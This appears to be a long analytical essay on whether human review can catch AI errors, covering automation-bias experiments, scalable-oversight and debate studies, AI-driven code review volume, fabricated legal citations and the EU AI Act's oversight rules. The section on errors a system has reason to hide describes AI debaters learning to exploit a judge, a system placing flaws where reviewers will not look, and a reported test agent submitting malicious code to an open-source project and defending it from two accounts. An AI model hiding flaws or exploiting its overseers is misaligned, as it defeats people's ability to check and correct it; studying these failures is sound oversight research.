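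Nightingale's February 2026 study separates trust in AI from trust in advice generally. Participants classified images with guidance that was right only half the time. The researchers told some that it came from people and others that it came from AI. In the AI group, those who liked AI did worse than those who didn't. Attitudes to AI made no such difference in the other group.

High stakes don't necessarily make people resist bad advice. Colin Holbrook and Alan Wagner ran a simulation in which participants sorted images into civilians and enemy combatants and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants were mostly right at first, but they reversed most of the judgements the robot disputed. They had seen pictures of civilian victims, and Holbrook believes they were trying hard.

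Other researchers have tested whether incentives and warnings help. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton School paid people for correct answers and told them after each item whether they had been right. Both measures reduced reliance on faulty AI but did not eliminate it. A team at Boston University warned some students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately, and those students checked its summaries significantly more often. A similar warning about complex mathematics had no significant effect. Some students already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics, and others said they had run out of time.

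A warning may work best where it tells people something they are ready to believe. This fits Sullivan & Cromwell, whose lawyers had received a very specific warning, less well than it fits the lawyers who didn't know a chatbot could invent a case.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, summarise research on the explanations that AI systems give for their advice. These explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with working it out alone. Looking up a case is much easier than finding a good precedent, so lawyers should be among the people who check, which makes their failure to do so more puzzling. Perhaps many of them never considered how much effort checking would take, because a well-formatted citation gave them no reason to.

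### Questioning a model that might be wrong

All of these studies show people relying on machines too much, but in most of them it is hard to separate people who didn't look from people who looked and misjudged. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments that required participants to look, designed to test whether people could oversee a model that knew more than they did. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, in this case that the model is usually right.

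The researchers recruited 192 participants online for Study 1. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always.

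Participants first gave their own guess as a probability. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without looking anything up elsewhere, and gave a final probability. The median time was about seven minutes a question. The instructions suggested ways to catch the model's errors, such as asking again in a new conversation to see whether its answers were consistent.

People mostly ended up agreeing with the model. On average, the probability they gave to its answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

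Each of the 192 participants got one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. Participants finished with the right answer on 72 of these questions, a rough catch rate of 38%. Guessing at random would have got about half right.

Even 38% overstates how often participants caught the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had no error to catch. In another 12 the participant seems to have clicked the wrong button, already known the answer, broken the rules by asking somebody else, or learned nothing useful and got it right anyway. That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, in which the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Participants also gave the wrong answer to about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right, so they lost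 more correct answers by doubting the model than they gained.

The participants sensed some difference between the model's right and wrong answers, but usually not enough to change their answer. Their odds on the model's answer (the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong) typically rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and only 2.2 when it was wrong.

Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each possible answer. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. The researchers hadn't planned the separate analysis of wrong answers, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. However, the probabilities that this group gave were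 less accurate overall, probably because they doubted a model that was right three times in four.

### The bonus that nobody earned

Study 1 also included a financial incentive, which had no significant effect on accuracy or confidence. The bonus was strange, though, so this result is weak evidence that money doesn't make people better reviewers.

The bonus was £6, on top of a payment of about £18, and it didn't depend on whether the participant answered correctly. In the months after the experiment, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a record of each participant's conversations and told it to imitate how the participant asked questions. It then answered 72 similar questions, on which it normally scored 75%. A participant would earn the bonus only if the imitation raised this score by at least ten percentage points. Nobody earned it, although one participant came very close, with a score of 84.9%.

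All participants could earn the bonus, but the researchers told only half of them about it. The other half, the comparison group, knew only that successful participants might be invited to further studies.

The bonus was small and delayed, and it depended on how well an AI system could copy someone's technique. A participant who spent an extra ten minutes getting an answer right would have had little reason to expect £6 for it. A lawyer's incentive is very different, since the penalty for filing a false citation follows from the lawyer's own mistake. The Wharton experiment is a better test because it paid for correct answers, and the money helped somewhat.

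### Twenty minutes of research

In Study 2, the participants had more time, better pay and access to the web. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had completed a trial version of the task. Each answered 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. They gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. They recorded their screens and weren't allowed to use AI tools for the research. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and the participants again knew that it was usually but not always right.

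Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) quote comments that explain how this happened in the shorter version of the study for an AI conference, also called *Confirmation Bias*. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. Another, unable to answer a legal question, wrote "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Both treated a failure to find a mistake as evidence that there was none. This is reasonable if the search would probably have found a mistake, but these searches probably wouldn't have.

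Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. They scored 73% and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought that only 39% of the suggestions would help a layperson find the right answer. A reviewer who follows an AI's advice about what to check in its work may spend their effort on the parts that are correct.

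Study 2 also has slightly better evidence on the effect of pay. The last 39 participants could earn $15 for each correct answer on most questions. Among people without the list, accuracy was 74% both before and after this change. This is only a hint, because the researchers changed some instructions at the same time and didn't assign people to the two pay schemes at random. But it suggests that these people were already trying and lacked the ability to judge correctly.

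Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They scored 73% on average, almost the same as the 106 people who saw one, but their scores varied much more. Two did better than all 106, and two did worse than nearly all of them. The scores of people who saw the AI's answer clustered around 74%, very close to its own 75%, as they would if most people usually accepted it. Seeing the answer may have held good researchers back, but a group of ten is too small to show that.

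### An earlier and more hopeful result

Recchia and colleagues were partly responding to an experiment with a more encouraging result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked non-experts to answer hard multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. The researchers knew the right answers and could score the participants. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a story of some 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

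In both tasks, people using the chatbot did better than either the chatbot alone or people alone. The table compares these results with those of Recchia and colleagues.

| Test | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed reading | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | 55% | 75% | 71% |
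| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2 | 73% (ten people, with web research) | 75% | 73–74% (with web research) |

The experiment was small, with five people doing each task, and the researchers left out the best one from each group, who had outscored the model without any help. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which let participants learn when to trust the chatbot. Real reviewers rarely get that feedback. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged these limits, and saw some participants accept false claims because the claims sounded confident and plausible.

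Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts to find out why people had done so well. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the chatbot, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model. If cross-examining the chatbot had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to lead to better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the chatbot's.

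This strategy can produce the whole gain on the exam questions. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers for certain, and the model is right 65% of the time on any kind of question. The person gets the 30% right, plus 65% of the remaining 70%, for a total of 75.5%. That is 10.5 points better than the model, even though the person judged none of its reasoning. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same person would improve on it by only 1.5 points. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the strategy gains nothing.

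The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, so the pattern would also appear if cross-examination helped a little on questions that people still often got wrong. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gain.

It doesn't explain the reading task, where nobody could know the answers beforehand and the length of the conversation made no difference. People had the story in front of them. Some asked the chatbot for a quotation that supported its answer and then searched the text for it, and others searched for names it had mentioned. This is very close to checking a quotation in a court opinion. People who could compare the model's claims with the source beat the model by ten points, while those in Study 1, who could only ask the model more questions, did worse than the model.

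### Which failure the citation cases show

As far as the records show, the lawyers mostly skipped checks. The lawyers in *Mata* and in the Louisiana case filed drafts that they hadn't checked, Feldman admitted to incomplete checks, and the Fifth Circuit found that Hersh had made none. An admission like Feldman's is fairly believable, since a lawyer who makes one is admitting to a breach of duty.

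Even when a lawyer admits nothing, a judge who finds an invented case in a brief can usually infer that nobody looked it up, because a search nearly always exposes it. The inference is weaker for misdescribed sources, so some of Demir's 933 matters may involve checks that missed the error. The same may be true of Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, which went through the firm's general review of citations.

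The records give good reason to think that lawyers rarely looked up the citations in the cases that reached a judge, but they provide almost no evidence of how often a lawyer who looks finds the error. A low catch rate can come from not looking or from not recognising the error. For example, lawyers would catch 4.9% of their false citations if they looked up 5% and recognised 98% of those, or if they looked up 10% and recognised 49%. The courts would see the same number of false citations in both cases.

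This matters because the claim that human review can't be relied on is mainly about reviewers who do look. Evidence that a conscientious reviewer, like the hypothetical Lowe, will miss an AI system's errors has to come from the experiments.

The experiments support that claim only under certain conditions. Most participants in Recchia's studies were not experts. Of the 116 people in Study 2, including the ten without AI answers, 16 reported professional experience or advanced study in medicine and 10 in law. Most were judging questions in fields they hadn't studied, like a layperson reading a legal brief. They also had to choose between two answers, while a lawyer who can't confirm a citation can leave it out. Recchia and colleagues warn that the bias may be weaker when the judges are experts and the answers are easier to evaluate.

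Some evidence suggests that experts do better. Verma's three legal analysts gave the expected answer on 84% to 88% of citations. They could read the opinions, were not shown an AI judgment that a citation was sound, and were doing a familiar task. They did much better than the laypeople in Study 1, who caught 38% of wrong answers, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

But expertise doesn't remove the problem. The mammographers in the screening study missed cancers they could recognise in other conditions, and Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices. Experts may also lose some of their skill if they use AI regularly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the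 psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people responsible for the cases the machine can't handle while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice.

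## Whether the lesson carries over to more capable systems

Newer models surpassed the ones in Recchia's experiments long ago. According to Premise 4, the errors of these newer models and their successors will be harder to check, in settings where reviewers are in no better position than the lawyers were.

Greater capability may change a reviewer's job in four ways, not all of which make it harder to protect people. The system makes fewer errors, but those that remain may take more expertise to find. Each reviewer has more output to check, and the system may have reason to hide some of its errors.

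### Fewer errors, perhaps worse ones

A fall in the error rate can outweigh a large drop in the quality of review. Suppose that 10% of a system's outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, leaving 2% of outputs with an uncaught error. A better system errs in only 1% of its outputs, but reviewers catch only 20% of those errors because they seldom see one and the remaining errors are harder to recognise. That leaves 0.8% of outputs with an uncaught error, so the people who rely on the outputs are better off despite the worse review.

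That conclusion changes if the errors do more harm, for example because people trust the better system with more important work. If each error does ten times the damage, the expected harm is four times as high as before.

| System | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Catch rate | Uncaught errors | Harm per error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 100 | 80% | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Stronger | 10 | 20% | 8 | 1 | 8 |
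| Stronger, on riskier work | 10 | 20% | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| The same, at the old catch rate | 10 | 80% | 2 | 10 | 20 |

With the old catch rate, the tenfold fall in errors and the tenfold rise in harm per error would cancel out, so the fourfold increase in expected harm comes entirely from weaker review. With the weaker review, the stronger system does more expected harm once each of its errors is more than 2.5 times as bad.

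None of the three inputs is well known. Researchers can measure error rates on test prompts, as Liu and colleagues did for false citations, but the rate in daily use depends on what people ask for. Almost nobody has measured catch rates outside experiments. The harm per error is a guess, and ten is just a round number. The calculation also assumes that reviewers miss harmful and harmless errors equally often. The true harm is lower than the estimate if the worst errors are the easiest to notice, and higher if they are the hardest.

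Reviewers catch less partly because errors become rare, and a designer can counter this by sending them only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind. They had people and an AI fact-checker judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The AI judged each sentence 50 times. On the 280 sentences where at most 62% of its verdicts agreed, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

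The AI was wrong on about two in five of those 280 sentences, compared with one in eight overall, so the reviewers were no longer looking for something rare. But nobody reviews the rest. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of them were among the 280. It had judged the other 125 or so consistently but wrongly. In the best version of the experiment, which reached 91.3% accuracy, these made up about three quarters of the remaining errors.

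Even this gain may not last, because it required people to be better than the AI at some identifiable part of the work. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people have more trouble adding anything when the AI alone does better than they do.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The citation cases already include errors that take more expertise to catch, since a misdescribed ruling takes far longer to expose than an invented one. Recchia and colleagues also concluded that the advantage reviewers get from knowing things the model doesn't shrinks as models improve. How much this matters depends on whether checking work is generally easier than producing it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have long disagreed about this. If checking is easier, people can hand over tasks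 that are beyond them and still judge the results.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth (2023), argues in the discussion of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that outsourcing usually succeeds because the customer could have done the work, is buying a standardised product, or only needs to keep up appearances. Where none of these applies, the customer mostly relies on experts to notice when other experts get it wrong. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, for instance, but other doctors have at least some idea of what could work. Wentworth's uncle hired someone to write an app to keep track of his customers, and it turned out slow and buggy. The uncle could see that, but he couldn't have told a competent programmer from an incompetent one beforehand.

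Several readers objected, including Jonathan Paulson, who pointed out that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone and that the modern world runs on work no single person fully understands. Another reader listed products that were hard to make but easy to judge. Anyone could see that the Apollo 11 astronauts had landed on the moon and come home, and a conventional trial could show that a new kind of vaccine worked. Wentworth accepted most of this. He and that reader agreed that alignment research is hard to hand over because nobody has such a test for it, though Wentworth expects people to get better at checking it as they understand the subject better.

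Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal for AI debate, has defended the more optimistic view in another exchange with Wentworth. He concedes that deciding whether an arbitrary piece of software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, but argues that a customer can insist on a program whose correctness is obvious and reject the rest. His main reply is that AI systems can find security flaws in code. Finding a flaw is very hard, but confirming one that somebody else has found is usually easy.

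Wentworth answered that people wouldn't notice most of the counterexamples, because a flaw that is hard to confirm is also hard to recognise. He thought the notorious unreliability of juries was indirect evidence for this, since it suggested to him that jurors can't recognise a real hole in one lawyer's case even when the other lawyer points it out. Christiano replied that people can test the claim on problems of graded difficulty, such as flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. They can also test it on subjects where the truth eventually comes out. For example, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by carrying out the attack. He had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

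Another participant raised what seems the more serious difficulty, that confirming flaws one at a time doesn't establish that none remain. If an AI reports a flaw, the programmer fixes it, and the AI then reports nothing, the programmer has to judge how strongly this suggests that the program has no other flaws. That depends on how good the AI is at finding flaws and whether it reports the ones it finds.

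The citation cases fit Christiano's account of single flaws well. MacMull sent Feldman a list of false citations that anyone could confirm in minutes. A missing precedent is an even better example, because a lawyer may need days to find it but can confirm it by reading one opinion once an opponent names it. But a judge can confirm both kinds of flaw with a lookup or a short reading. The cases are harder for premise 4 when the critic can offer only an argument and the reviewer has to decide whether to believe it.

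### What AI critics and debates add

In debate experiments, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that each system will expose the weaknesses in the other's case, so that the judge only has to follow the exchange. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which they assign so that it is correct half of the time.

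Early results were mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after people debated and 74% after one person argued alone. When AI systems took those roles, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after one system argued alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that AI-written critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries and code in experiments from 2022 and 2024, although the AI critics sometimes invented problems.

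Two newer experiments are more favourable to debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two AI debaters or one AI adviser, all versions of GPT-4o with access to sources. Each format was used in 448 sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser.

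The single adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. In 140 such sessions, judges kept their correct answer only 49% of the time. The adviser also did some good. In the 83 sessions where the judge had started out wrong and the adviser argued for the right answer, judges switched to it 75% of the time. Judges moved towards the adviser whichever side it took, but more often when it was right.

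Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human judges across five experiments. The debates covered scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge read one debate in which both sides had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not really change with a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%).

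These gains are encouraging, but the judges were still far from reliable. Judges in the debate group began below 50% partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic, so some of the gain was recovery from a low start. They finished less than eight points above chance. Accuracy reached 65.3% when the researchers combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to the confident ones. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Confidence was some guide to correctness. In the pooled data, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the judges.

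The single adviser in these experiments also misleads people more often than a real assistant would, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia's participants, whose model was usually right, gained a good deal from talking to it. So the comparison shows that debate protects people from a misleading adviser better than the adviser's own replies do, but not that debate beats an ordinary chatbot that is right nine times in ten.

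Jain and colleagues found that the form of AI help also matters. They tested several versions of their fact-checker's output on the 280 difficult sentences. When people saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and significantly worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. When they saw only search results and quoted passages, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and from 61.5% to 64.0% where it was wrong. The second increase could easily be chance, but the help at least did not lower their accuracy. A version with two opposed AI arguments neither helped nor hurt.

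In the evidence-only version, the AI does the tedious work of finding the passage and leaves the verdict to the person. A tool for lawyers would show the paragraph of the opinion on which a claim rests, without saying that the citation is sound. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind safety plan, warns of the alternative, in which raters are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation and always defer to it.

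The benefit faded with practice, however. In a later round, people working without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. Evidence alone no longer made a significant difference on the hard ones, and people who saw the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, did worse than those who had no help. An organisation that tests a review tool on beginners can't assume it will still work a few months later.

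The most direct evidence for premise 4 comes from a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises. They measured how often a weaker AI successfully oversaw a stronger one in four settings, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For the same gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate. Success declined in all four settings as the overseen system grew stronger. The overseers were AI models, so the rate of decline for people is unknown.

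Using a trusted but weaker AI as the judge doesn't solve this either. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance. Three small open models also did worse with debate, one of them significantly.

### More output per reviewer

Better systems change how hard each check is and also produce more to check. The best evidence for this increase comes from software rather than law. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main code, just as a partner signs off an associate's brief.

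He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year, and the company did not limit developers' use of AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

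AI caused only part of this growth. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, they put the effect of AI at about 1.46 times. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

The company coped partly by having people do more review, but mostly by handing review to AI tools. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. About half of pull requests still got an approval without any comment.

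At 3.1 times the volume, a 21% share means about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, written by about 1.5 times as many people. Each reviewer therefore did roughly as much careful work as before, while the extra output got an approval without comment or no human review at all. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The lawyers who filed unread drafts skipped a check that would have taken them an hour or two, whereas these reviewers seem to have reached the limit of what they could do, which is the overload that Naito describes.

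The usual signs of worsening code barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the main code fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, though the share left unmerged therefore rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

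One reading is that human review mattered less than people thought. If AI-written code is about as good as the old code, or AI reviewers catch what people used to catch, a company can have people review a smaller share of its changes and lose little.

The other reading is that these measures depend on human checking, which now covered a smaller share of the code. The merge rate is the share of proposed changes that reviewers accept, so it will stay high if they approve more changes without careful checking. A revert happens only when somebody notices a problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of changes are faulty and people notice 40% of the faults soon enough to undo them, which gives a revert rate of 2%. If 8% are faulty and people notice only 25%, the rate is still 2%. The court records have the same weakness, because they include only the false citations that somebody noticed.

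He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they can't rule out slower problems such as hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain. That seems right. An audit would settle more. For example, experienced engineers could examine a random sample of merged changes from before and after the shift without knowing which was which.

One company with unlimited AI budgets is an extreme case, but others report similar pressure. Bodkin and colleagues looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when they weighted the figures by contributor, so a minority of very prolific contributors may account for it. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to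 Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to help them review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. StrongDM, a software company, goes furthest, instructing its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

More output could also make the stronger system in the example more harmful overall, even if each of its errors does no more harm. Its rate of uncaught errors was 0.8%, against 2% for the weaker system. If it produces 3.1 times as much, people receive about 25 uncaught errors for every 20 they received before.

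### Errors that a system has reason to hide

An invented citation is a mistake, not an attempt to deceive, and it gives the volume and page where the case should be, so a reader can easily check it. Even in *Mata*, ChatGPT produced the fake opinions only in response to a request for copies. The citation cases therefore provide almost no evidence about errors that a system benefits from concealing.

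Such an error arises when the system's goal, or the score it is trained to raise, depends on the reviewer not noticing something. A check is less likely to catch this kind of error than an honest mistake. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 10 of 100 files. If an honest mistake is equally likely to be in any file, the reviewer has a 10% chance of opening the right one. A system that can predict which 10 files the reviewer will read can put the flaw in one of the other 90, and the chance falls to zero. Christiano accepts that security is hard to verify because the attacker needs only one good hiding place, while the defender has to cover them all.

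Ordinary training can teach AI systems to exploit an overseer's weaknesses without any plan to deceive. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained AI debaters by rewarding them for convincing a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, which found that training with debate reduced this kind of exploitation compared with a standard method.

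Reviewers also learn more from catching sabotage than from catching an honest mistake, because one proven case of sabotage is a reason to distrust everything the system has done. Christiano argues that delegation to AI therefore needs only a meaningful probability of catching fraud, not a high one. Suppose a system hides a flaw in 1% of its outputs and reviewers catch 20% of these. Over 500 outputs, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one. On average, about four flaws would still get through, so the argument works for flaws that recur and do limited damage, but not for a system that behaves well until the stakes are high enough.

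In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The project's maintainer rejected it after a student raised the alarm, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI had given the agent open internet access and disabled some of its safety filters, so the case doesn't show how often agents do this. It does show that people can catch an error that a system is actively hiding, though in this case only narrowly. The agent altered the code and defended it from two accounts, and the student, who didn't know he was arguing with an AI, began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right.

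## Rules and designs that rely on a human reviewer

A person can catch even an error that a system is hiding, as that student did, but a safeguard has to make that likely. Some safeguards that rely on a human reviewer specify who is responsible for an error, some require a person to carry out a check, and others organize the work so that the check happens.

A shop owner worried about missing cash has the same choices. The owner can make the cashier pay for any shortage, tell the cashier to count the till every night, or buy a till that stays locked each morning until someone enters the previous night's count. Making the cashier pay recovers the money but prevents a shortage only if the threat works. Telling the cashier to count works only if the cashier does it when nobody is watching. The locked till ensures that someone enters a number every day, but a cashier in a hurry could make one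 up.

To deal with false citations, a court can hold the lawyer who signs a brief responsible for its errors, require somebody to look up every case, or use a filing system that rejects a brief until every citation matches a real case. Courts and legislatures have mostly written rules of the first two kinds and left the design of the work to others.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known law on human oversight. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or score borrowers. It generally covers a tool that helps a judge research the law, but not a lawyer's drafting tool.

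Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

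The Act therefore does more than assign blame, because a supplier breaks it by selling a system that nobody can oversee, even if no error has occurred. But it mostly makes checks possible without requiring anyone to do them. Making overseers aware of automation bias is also a weak defence against it, since warnings had mixed results in the Boston University experiment. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

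Article 14 does require a check for one use, identifying people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks matter because two people who rely on each other can catch fewer errors than one careful person.

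Naito reads Article 14 as presuming that reviewers can scrutinise whatever they approve. Scrutiny takes time, and he cites evidence that when a promotion cuts the hours a patent examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are on average less likely to be valid.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until then, nobody can measure how well Article 14 works in practice.

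### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with the research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. The policies therefore give a false sense of security, and they let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for a faulty tool by blaming the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

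Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case. For example, a welfare office that wanted software to flag possible fraud could first test its staff on a set of flags, some of them wrong, and publish how many of the wrong ones they rejected.

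The citation cases only partly support Green's argument, because they are mostly evidence that people didn't check, and he is concerned with people who check but can't recognize the errors. His remedy would still address both problems, since a trial of the staff would give a low catch rate whether they had skipped the check or misjudged the flag. However, staff who know they are in a trial will probably check more carefully than they would a year later.

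In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control, and so protects the reputation of the machine. She compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, lost control. Elish argues that blaming the pilots hid how much the automation had contributed to the crash.

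Most lawyers who file invented cases are not in this position, since they could have held back the brief. But fair blame can still do little to prevent the next error. Calvert reports that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let T. Michael Morgan, of the large firm Morgan & Morgan, appear in a case. A Wyoming court had sanctioned Morgan in 2025 for permitting motions that cited eight nonexistent cases, which the firm's own AI platform had invented. The Massachusetts judge saw no sign that he had learned from the sanction. Punishing Morgan gives him a reason to check citations, but the platform will change only if the firm decides to change it.

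### What courts ask lawyers to certify

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that later sanctioned Hersh, proposed requiring anyone filing a document to certify either that no generative AI program had helped draft it or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Commentary in Texas Lawbook called the proposal well-intentioned but largely redundant, and warned that it might lead to side disputes about the certificates.

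Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners sent comments. According to Elrod, many argued that existing rules already require lawyers to submit accurate information. The court accepted this, dropped the proposal in June 2024 and posted a reminder of the duty on its website. Twenty months later, Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem was "getting worse—not better". The court fined Hersh $2,500, though it had no rule specific to AI.

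The rule was legally redundant, as its critics objected, because lawyers already had the duty. A certificate might still have changed what they did, since a person who knows a duty can benefit from a reminder when filing. But Hersh left AI out of her first answer to the judges, and when they asked directly, she admitted only to using it to organise and structure her arguments. A lawyer willing to do that might also have falsely certified that no AI was involved. Naito similarly argues that if nobody can verify disclosure at scale, a reader still has to treat every submission as possibly AI-written.

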